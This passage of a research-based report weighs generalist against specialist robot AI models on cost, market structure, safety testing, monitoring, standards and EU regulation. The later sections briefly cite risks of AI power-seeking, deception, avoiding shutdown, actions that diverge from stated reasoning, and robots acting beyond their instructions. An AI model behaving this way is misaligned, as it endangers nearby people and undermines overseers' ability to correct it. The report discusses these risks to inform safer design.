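The same reasoning applies to ten robots with ten jobs, but the costs differ. Adding a product to a car plant requires new tooling, whereas a trained policy is a file that a company can copy to an identical robot for almost nothing. A company could therefore load ten specialist policies onto each of ten identical robots, and any robot could do any of the jobs without a broad model, as long as each robot has a suitable gripper and can reach the parts. If the grippers and fixtures are the expensive part, it may make more sense to follow the chain design and equip each robot for two jobs instead of ten.

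This helps only with a known set of products whose volumes vary. A saved specialist is no use for a product that nobody has made before, where a broad model has the advantage. The analysis also leaves out the time lost in switching, which may be substantial if a person has to change the fixtures.

At the Shanghai meeting, Wang Cong of D-Robotics proposed a similar compromise for the models themselves. Wang compared current robots to an earlier generation of machines built for a single setting, and suggested that "small" foundation models could connect several operations first. Wang thought most companies can't afford to train a large one.

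### The debate at IROS

A plenary panel at IROS in Pittsburgh debated the same choice on 30 September 2026, under the title "Should robots be generalists or specialists?" (Smith, 2026, *What's coming up at #IROS2026?*). The moderators, Ken Goldberg and Andrea Bajcsy, defined a generalist as a robot that can do everything humans can, and a specialist as one that performs specific tasks quickly and reliably. By these definitions, factories and warehouses already use specialists, but generalists do not exist yet.

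Matthew Mason, a roboticist who spoke for the specialists along with Nancy Amato, Toshi Fukuda and Yu Sun, later published the argument in *Should robots be generalists or specialists?* (2026). He describes each robot as covering a region of all the tasks anyone might give a robot. A welding robot covers a small region and a human-equivalent robot a large one. The same applies to animals. An octopus can do things that a person can't, and nobody thinks that every animal should become human. Mason accepts that some robots should be generalists, and concludes that "the right mix of generalists and specialists depends on the application". In a kitchen, for example, the person is the generalist, and the dishwasher and rice cooker are the specialists.

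The animal comparison is the weaker one, because evolution can't copy a skill from one species into another, whereas a developer can give thousands of robots the same model overnight. The kitchen comparison is more persuasive because it is economic. Households buy a dishwasher because they wash dishes every day, which means a large *N* in the cost formula, but most don't buy a machine for coring pineapples.

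Mason also treats the generalist mainly as a humanoid body, which leaves the choice of model open. A dishwasher-shaped robot could still run a broad model. Chef Robotics' *The Case for Verticalized Embodiments in Physical AI* (2026) predicts that companies will increasingly share the intelligence while the bodies stay highly specialised. Chef Robotics sells robots of this kind, so the prediction suits its business, but it is consistent with the evidence on pretraining and fixtures.

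Georgia Chalvatzaki, Katerina Fragkiadaki, Philipp Wu and Huazhe Xu argued for generalists. Outside the debate, developers of broad models usually argue from the cost of repeating work. Zhu's example was pharmacies and Wang Xiaogang's was changing parts. Wang added that a retail robot may face more than ten thousand kinds of product, far too many for separate training. The argument is strong where tasks change often, but it gives a factory with one stable product no reason to pay for a broad model. A related debate at another robotics conference, ICRA, in 2025 compared learning from data with using engineers' mathematical models. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* quotes Russ Tedrake as expecting that "we'll probably need both data and models".

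### Specialising in a person

The set-up cost per cycle is high in homes because each task is repeated so few times. A household that does five loads of laundry a week does 260 a year, so even the broad model's $5,000 set-up would cost about $19 a load in the first year. No company could afford to send an engineer to train a separate policy for every chore in every house.

*Position: Assistive AI requires Personalized Specialists, not Generalists*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that the best assistants will be specialists. It defines a specialist by its close connection to one user and that user's surroundings, rather than by a narrow list of tasks. A home robot of this kind might fold clothes, clear the table and fetch medicine, each the way its household prefers, but the usual definition would class it as a generalist because it does so many different tasks.

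The most important data for such a robot come after delivery, from its own attempts and the user's reactions. Part of the set-up therefore happens during ordinary use, which adds little cost for the company but takes the user's time and patience. A system that learns this way can also reinforce its own errors, which *Position* lists as a research problem. If a robot puts the knives in the wrong drawer and nobody objects, it may treat the silence as approval.

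*VisionClaw* (2026), a study of an assistant built into smart glasses, gives some support to the idea that usefulness grows after delivery. People at first asked mostly simple questions about weather and news. Weeks later, once the system had accumulated notes and connections to their calendars and email, they asked for things like briefings before meetings. The study calls this a "data network effect", because more use makes the assistant more valuable, which encourages more use. But the glasses don't handle objects, so the study offers little evidence about whether a robot's physical skills would improve in the same way. A robot could learn where a family keeps its cups without getting better at picking them up.

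### Who would gain

A broad model is expensive to create but cheap to copy. Generalist raised $400 million in 2026, according to *Generalist*, a page by Radical Ventures, which led the round. If the company spent all of that on one model, the cost per robot would be $400,000 across a thousand robots and $400 across a million. Small manufacturers could then use a model that none of them could have paid for alone.

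The same arithmetic favours a few large suppliers, because the supplier with the most customers can charge each of them the least. *Race to Supply Robot Brains*, by the investment research firm Sacra, describes Physical Intelligence, Generalist and Skild as competing to supply one control layer for many kinds of robot. Zhu told the Shanghai meeting that foundation-model companies that avoid the expense of pretraining their own models would certainly stay small.

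A dominant supplier could also charge more. In the 90-day example, the broad model's running cost could rise from 5 cents to 9.8 before a specialist built from scratch became cheaper. The limit is much lower for customers who can fine-tune a model with public parameters, such as π0, which Physical Intelligence released in February 2025, because a fine-tuned specialist is already the cheapest choice in this example. Suppliers therefore have the most power over customers with short, varied jobs and no staff who can train a model.

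Specialised models give an advantage to companies that have many similar workstations and own the recordings from them. Amazon can spread the cost of a parcel-picking model over many arms, and its competitors can't buy the records of past picks that the model learned from. Goldfeder and colleagues expect competition to push the market towards specialised models, since customers will abandon systems that are too costly or unreliable for their field in favour of better-matched ones. That seems right for large, stable jobs, but a better-matched system may never be built for small ones, because no one would recover the cost.

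Most arrangements will probably involve several companies. Zhu expects model companies to supply the base model and tools, and other firms to collect data, build the robots and install them at each site. A fine-tuned specialist would combine a supplier's model with a factory's recordings, so the companies would have to agree in the contract on who may reuse what the robot learns. A factory that sends its recordings back to the supplier helps improve a model that its competitors also rent. By keeping them, it would preserve its advantage and could take the data to another supplier if the price goes up.

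## How the choice affects safety

A robot that fails once in 100 attempts may be good enough to pack phones, but not if each failure injures someone. Accidents have to be so rare that an ordinary trial would be unlikely to show one. A robot with one job has an advantage here because its designers can list most of the situations it will meet, though a generalist model may recognise a danger that nobody listed.

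### What testing can prove

Suppose a robot has the same probability *q* of a dangerous failure in every attempt. The chance that it completes *n* independent attempts without one is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *q* is the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives q ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

To show that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, a company needs about 30,000 attempts without a failure. GEN-1's run of 1,800 packed blocks is only enough to show a rate below about one in 600.

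One failure during the test raises the requirement to about 47,000 attempts. The robot must also be far better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is exactly one in 10,000, it has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 attempts without a failure. For a 95% chance, its failure rate must be about one in 585,000.

The requirement grows with the number of tasks if the results for one task reveal nothing about the others:

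| Aim of the test | Clean attempts needed | Time for one robot at one attempt a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100, one task | 300 | 5 hours |
| Below 1 in 10,000, one task | 30,000 | 21 days |
| Below 1 in 10,000, each of 50 tasks | 1.5 million | 2.9 years |
| Below 1 in 10,000, each of 1,000 tasks | 30 million | 57 years |

Even one serious injury per 10,000 cycles is far too many. At that rate, a robot that completes 5,760 cycles a day would cause a serious injury every 1.7 days on average. Showing that it causes fewer than one every ten years would take about 63 million cycles without a serious injury, so testing alone can't show that even a specialised model is safe.

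A robot that accepts open-ended instructions has no finite list of tasks to test. Even a vocabulary of 20 actions, 100 objects and 30 places gives 60,000 instructions, and 3.6 billion ways to give two in a row. Whether an instruction is safe can also depend on the circumstances. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of turning off a building's electricity, which is safe only during scheduled maintenance. Someone who asks a robot to clean the kitchen also expects it, without saying so, not to mix bleach with ammonia. Sinha and colleagues consider it infeasible to list all such constraints.

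Testing a generalist is practical only if evidence carries over from one task to another. One way to achieve this is for a company to draw its tests at random from the requests its robots actually receive. If 30,000 such tests produce no failures, the company can put an upper bound on the average failure rate across all requests, including those it never tested. But a single task could be much more dangerous than the average. With 50 equally common tasks, each gets about 600 tests, so any one of them could still fail as often as once in 200 attempts. The bound also stops applying when people start making different requests.

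Simulation can supply millions of attempts, but it has a similar limit. The real failure rate can't exceed the simulated failure rate plus the rate at which the real robot fails where the simulation shows a success. Measuring the rate of these missed failures requires real trials paired with simulated ones, and the 3/n rule applies to those pairs too. If 1,000 pairs show no missed failures, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%. Sinha and colleagues call for rigorous ways to combine large, imperfect simulations with a few real tests. Such methods could make testing much cheaper, but simulation will probably still be better at finding dangerous failures than at proving that there are none left.

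Robots already at work collect safety evidence fastest. A fleet of 500, each completing a cycle every 15 seconds, makes 30,000 attempts in 15 minutes. However, the people around the robots bear the risk while the evidence accumulates, and results from before a model update are weaker evidence of how the robots will behave after it. A company can keep a specialist model unchanged for years, but if it relies on a general model in the cloud, the provider may replace that model on its own schedule.

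### How specialists and generalists fail

A single-task policy produces a movement for any image, including one unlike anything in its training data. A policy trained only on boxes was never trained to distinguish a hand from cardboard, so it may continue its task when someone reaches into the bin. Toyota's single-task policies lost more performance than its fine-tuned specialists when conditions changed, but the bigger safety problem is that an ordinary policy gives no warning when it meets a situation its training did not cover.

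Engineers can add a separate monitor that gives the warning. One method, *conformal prediction*, makes few assumptions about the model being monitored. The company records 1,000 normal cycles, gives each a score for how unusual it looks, and sets the alarm at a score that only 1% of them exceed. As long as normal conditions stay the same, about 1% of later normal cycles will set off a false alarm. At 5,760 cycles a day, that is about 58 false alarms, so the company would probably record many more cycles and set a higher threshold. The method limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the monitor will detect a hazard, since a hazard can get an ordinary score.

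This kind of monitoring suits a specialist because the company owns the training data and knows what normal looks like. Unfamiliar situations are hard even to define for a model trained on much of the internet, and Sinha and colleagues ask what "out-of-distribution" would mean in that case. They add that a common older technique, training several copies of a model and checking whether they agree, takes too much computing power at this scale. A generalist could ask a person for help when it is unsure, but too many requests would overwhelm the person and remove much of the benefit of having the robot.

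Generalists can also fail in normal conditions by misinterpreting an instruction. In Apple's trials, robot foundation models sometimes picked up a hammer they had been instructed to leave. The same mistake with a medicine bottle could be serious. A single-task policy has no instruction to misinterpret, but it will also keep going when someone shouts at it to stop, unless the robot has a separate stop control.

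A broad model may also attempt something nobody tested, as some of Generalist's models did when they began sorting blocks by colour. Sorting blocks is harmless, but a company that had tested only placing them would have no safety data on sorting. Understanding a task well doesn't guarantee safe movements. Astra did well on RoboDojo but moved real robots unsafely.

People could catch some of these errors by reading a robot's plan before it moves, since general AI models produce readable plans. But Sinha and colleagues warn that a robot's actions can differ from its stated reasoning. A robot can also carry out a sound plan badly, for example by gripping a bag of crisps so hard that it crushes them.

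### Tests of whether models recognise danger

A robot run by a language model can now take rules in English. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) recalls that in 2009, roboticists dismissed the idea of building Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics into machines, objecting that the laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?" The paper introduced the first ASIMOV benchmark, which tests whether models recognise unsafe situations and actions. It also used AI to draft "constitutions", sets of safety rules based on examples of undesirable situations.

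Its successor, ASIMOV-2.0, starts from American hospital records of real injuries. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill in their mouth that came from a grandmother's pill case. The model has to identify the likely injury and its severity, then judge whether a proposed action, such as telling the grandmother, would reduce the risk. The benchmark also includes generated videos of accidents and a test of whether models respect a robot's physical limits. For example, the model is told that its robot can't lift more than 20 kilograms and has to point to the objects in a picture that the robot can safely handle.

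Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, report these results for the leading models of September 2025, which included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1:

| Test | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the likely injury from a written scenario | 319 scenarios | 92.3% correct on average |
| Judge whether the risk is highly severe | Same scenarios | 88.7% correct on average |
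| Judge how an action changes the risk | Same scenarios | 74% for the top models |
| Judge the severity of the risk after the action | Same scenarios | 66% for the top models |
| Point only to objects within the robot's limits | 164 pictures | Violations in 38.6% to 75% of cases |
| Find the last moment to prevent an injury | 287 videos | Gemini 2.5 Pro within half a second in 56% |

The models were much better at naming a danger than at judging what to do about it, and a robot has to do both. A score of 74% on judging the effect of an action reflects real understanding, since always choosing the most common answer would score 38%, but it still means a wrong judgement in about one case in four. The models also recognised risks less accurately on video than in text, by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. The video scores are more relevant because robots work from cameras.

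These scores are more than a year old. General AI models have since become far better at controlling robots, and current ones would probably score much higher on ASIMOV-2.0.

*A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (2026) interprets the benchmark as showing that models need targeted training, not just scale, to understand physical safety. This overstates the evidence, because the larger model in each family generally did better. Targeted training does help, though. After Jindal and colleagues trained a robotics version of Gemini on just 200 pictures with safety constraints, it violated fewer constraints than any of the major models, and its pointing accuracy did not change significantly.

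This kind of training could also make a specialist safer, provided it starts from a model that understands images and text. A small policy trained from scratch lacks general knowledge, such as what a child or a pill is, so its developers have to add a separate system that has it.

A robot also has to recognise danger in time. A cup that slides off an 80-centimetre-high table hits the floor in 0.4 seconds, while a general AI model may pause for several seconds before each movement. Jindal and colleagues found that the smaller, faster models that could run on a robot generally recognised danger less well than large ones. However, many hazards that take common sense to recognise develop slowly. Sinha and colleagues observe that breaking a constraint based on the meaning of a scene tends to cause harm after a longer delay. A blanket on a space heater may take minutes to catch fire, which gives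 a large, slow model time to detect it, but preventing a collision requires a much faster system.

### Protection that does not depend on the model

Factories keep people safe by putting the robot behind a fence or limiting its speed and force near people, rather than by relying on its program. ISO 10218-1 (ISO, 2025), a standard for industrial robots, lists several protective functions, including a protective stop, speed limits, *speed and separation monitoring*, and *power and force limiting*.

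Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the robot when someone comes too close. In simplified form, the minimum distance is

distance = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C

where v_h is the speed of the approaching person, v_r is the robot's speed towards them, T_r is the time the system takes to react, T_s is the time the robot then takes to stop, *B* is how far it travels while stopping, and *C* is a margin for measurement errors. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres a second towards an arm moving at 1 metre a second. If the system reacts in 0.1 seconds, the arm stops in another 0.3 seconds over 15 centimetres, and the margin is 20 centimetres, the minimum distance is 1.09 metres. At a quarter of the speed, with a stopping time of 0.1 seconds and a stopping distance of 1 centimetre, it is about 0.56 metres.

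Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it gentle. When an arm hits a hand, the energy of the impact, ½μv², goes into compressing the hand, which takes F²/2k. Setting the two equal gives the peak force:

F = v√(μk)

*v* is the speed of the impact, *k* is the stiffness of the hand, and μ is the effective mass of the hand and robot together, 1/(1/m_hand + 1/m_robot). With a 0.6-kilogram hand, a 10-kilogram robot arm and a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre, the force is about 206 newtons at 1 metre a second and about 52 newtons at 0.25 metres a second.

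Neither formula includes a term for the policy, so a separate controller can enforce the limits whichever model chooses the movements. A company can test that controller once and use the result for every task with the same arm, tool and load. That result carries over to new tasks better than any other evidence about a generalist's safety. Apple's trials depended on this kind of separate safeguard, because AMP1 sometimes collided with things and triggered the arm's automatic stop.

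The limits slow robots down, but they usually slow specialists less. A robot with one fixed job can often work behind a fence at full speed. A home robot has to work among people, so it needs the limits most of the time.

These layers respond to distance, speed and force, but not to what the robot is holding. The force calculation assumes blunt contact, so a force within the limit can still cause a serious cut if the robot is holding a knife. The designer of a can-packing cell can rule this out, but the designer of a kitchen robot has to assume that it will handle knives. Force limits also do not prevent chemical hazards, such as a robot mixing bleach with ammonia.

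Developers of broad models therefore combine several layers of safeguards. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google DeepMind's layers range from reasoning about hazards before acting to low-level collision avoidance. However, Sinha and colleagues point out that mismatches in timing or representation between layers can produce unsafe behaviour that neither layer would produce alone. They also suggest that automatic safeguards for a generalist may have to be "safety generalists" themselves. If so, the safeguards would be about as hard to test as the robot.

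Stopping a robot is not always safe. An arm bolted to a bench can usually stop without harming anyone, but a two-legged robot that loses power may fall on someone nearby.

### What the rules assume about intended use

Safety rules for machines generally begin with a description of what the machine is for. ISO 10218-1 does not use the term "collaborative robot", because only a complete application can be shown to be safe for work alongside people. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* explains that a robot application includes the tool on the end of the arm, the intended use, the task program and the workpiece.

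All four are fixed for a specialist on a production line. With a generalist, a new instruction can change the task, the object and even the tool in a few seconds. If every such change creates a new application, someone has to reassess the risks each time, which would defeat the purpose of a generalist. An integrator, the company that installs the robot, could instead define the use by its physical limits, such as moving closed packages of up to five kilograms between two benches. The assessment would then cover any package the model handles within those limits.

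Part 2 of the ISO standard, which covers applications, excludes consumer products and service robots that the public can reach. The US version is voluntary, but ISHN's *Updated standard for industrial robots covers safety, offers clarification* notes that it falls under employers' legal duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards.

Existing standards don't fit humanoids well. IEEE (2025), an engineering association, observes that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed or stays upright without having to balance. A proposal on the website of BSI, the British standards body, adds that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of robots that move around. ISO is therefore writing a new standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that could become unstable without power, whether they have legs or wheels. By June 2026, ISO was consulting its committee on a draft. *How global safety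 standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a company that takes part in the work, gives a three-year timeline from July 2025, which points to publication around mid-2028. Companies are putting humanoids to work in factories before a dedicated standard exists, and the new one will not cover homes.

European Union law also depends on intended use. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027 and defines intended use as use in line with the manufacturer's instructions. The manufacturer also has to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning other uses that may result from readily predictable human behaviour. A can-packing robot has few uses of either kind. People will predictably ask a robot that takes spoken requests to do almost anything, so its manufacturer has to restrict what it accepts or assess far more risks.

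The Regulation adds requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour". Their control systems must not cause actions beyond the machine's "defined task and movement space", and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. A robot that starts sorting blocks when its defined task is to put one in a bowl would seem to violate the first requirement. But the Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a policy whose parameters stay fixed after delivery. It seems to apply more clearly to a system like AMP1, which rewrites its own notes and code between attempts.

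Machine-learning systems that evolve in this way and perform safety functions also need an assessment by an outside body. This gives manufacturers a reason to leave safety functions to conventional controllers and use the learned model only for the task itself. A later software change counts as a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer did not plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require new protective measures. A factory that retrains a robot for a different job therefore has to check whether the original safeguards are still sufficient.

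The EU's AI Act was going to apply its high-risk rules directly to some machinery. To avoid an overlap with the Machinery Regulation, the EU decided in July 2026 that most of these rules would no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* welcomes the prospect of a single assessment but cautions that the effect depends on what the Commission writes.

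| Rule | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 and 10218-2 | Industrial robots and their applications | Published in 2025 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that balance actively | Committee draft in June 2026 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machinery sold or used in the EU | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| Added requirements for high-risk AI in machinery | AI safety components and machines that are AI systems | Due to apply by 2 August 2028 |

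The Machinery Regulation will apply for about 18 months before the added AI requirements do. Even after that, many robot policies may fall outside those requirements. The amended AI Act counts a part as a safety component if it performs a safety function or if its failure endangers people or property. A policy controlling an arm behind a fence would probably meet neither condition, however poor the policy, but one controlling an arm that works next to people might qualify, depending on how well the arm's force limits contain a failure.

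The AI Act also regulates general-purpose AI models according to their capabilities, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains. A company such as OpenAI therefore has duties for a model like Astra, whichever machine the model controls. But those duties concern the model as a whole, and the manufacturer still has to show that the robot is safe.

### When every robot runs the same model

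Sharing a model does not necessarily increase the expected number of robot failures, but it makes them happen together. Suppose a company has 1,000 robots, and each policy has a 2% chance per year of being withdrawn because of a serious fault. With 20 independent specialists running 50 robots each, the company has a 33% chance of withdrawing at least one policy during the year, but almost no chance of withdrawing them all. With one shared model, it has a 2% chance of having to stop all 1,000 robots. The average is 20 robots stopped per year in both cases.

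Twenty specialists fine-tuned from the same broad model can inherit the same faults. If half of the 2% risk comes from faults in that base model, there is about a 1% chance each year that all twenty fail together. The company may be unable to check for such faults in advance because, as Sinha and colleagues note, robot developers often can't see all the data used to train the models they build on. Sharing a base model also has a benefit, since a fault on one robot shows the company that the others may have it too, and one corrected model can repair them all. Updating a few robots first limits the damage if the correction makes things worse.

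A robot that depends on a model in a distant data centre can also lose its connection. The European Union requires that such an interruption not create a hazard. The robot must not start unexpectedly or drop what it is holding, and nothing may prevent it from stopping. A lost connection does not affect a specialist that runs on the robot. An arm controlled from the cloud could finish the last movement it received and then hold still, which is safe over an empty table but not when the arm is holding a pan of oil over a lit stove. A generalist that depends on the cloud therefore needs a local system that can finish the dangerous part of a job.

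The opportunities for deliberate misuse also grow with the range of things a robot can do.

### Bounded services or general agents

Eric Drexler made the best-known case for keeping AI systems to bounded tasks in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler observes that people want particular things done, such as translating a document or designing a part. A separate AI service can do each task within a set time and budget. AI can also develop new services, so a collection of services could eventually do anything people ask without any one system having broad, long-term goals of its own.

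Drexler argues that separate systems with short jobs would be safer than a single general agent. A system that only has to finish a short job has little to gain from acquiring resources or avoiding being switched off, and separate systems can check one another's work. Sinha and colleagues list power-seeking and deception among the long-term risks of generalist robots. They expect the pressure to gather resources to increase when robots work over long periods under high uncertainty.

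In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen argued against a related proposal, that AI should only give advice and leave the decisions to humans. Gwern thought such tools would lose out to agents, partly because waiting for a person to approve each step is slow and expensive. Agents should also become more capable, because they can choose what to try next and learn from the result, as AMP1 did when it practised on RoboDojo.

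Gwern's argument is very strong against a robot that only advises, because nobody wants to approve every grasp on a packing line. It is weaker against Drexler's proposal, because a service can act without human approval and still have a bounded task, as a packing robot already does. Competition may even favour the bounded system on cost when the job is stable, but changing work creates pressure to switch to a general agent.

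Many narrow policies now come from broad models, which complicates Drexler's case. A fine-tuned specialist has a bounded job, but it may keep some of the broad model's other abilities even if the robot no longer uses them. A small policy trained on a larger model's recorded behaviour, as in *FIERCE*, is more clearly bounded, because it learns only from the recordings and its own practice. It could still copy the larger model's mistakes.

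For a robot with one fixed job, much of the safety benefit that Drexler describes can come from limits outside the model. A company can fix the instruction, reset the robot's memory after each task, restrict the arm to a small area and give the model no access to other systems. Under these limits, a broad model has few opportunities to do anything but its job, although it may still do that job badly. The limits are much harder to apply in a home, where the robot is useful because it moves around, remembers things and accepts new requests.

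NVIDIA's ASPIRE and MicroFactory's system, in which a general AI model writes the program that runs the robot, come closest to Drexler's proposal. Engineers can read the program, test it and keep it unchanged. But MicroFactory's robot calls the general model again for anything the program doesn't cover, so the model takes control in the situations nobody has tested. MicroFactory could keep the arm still while the model diagnoses the problem, and run the new code in simulation before the robot uses it. That would add a delay to every exception, and Gwern expects competition to remove such delays.
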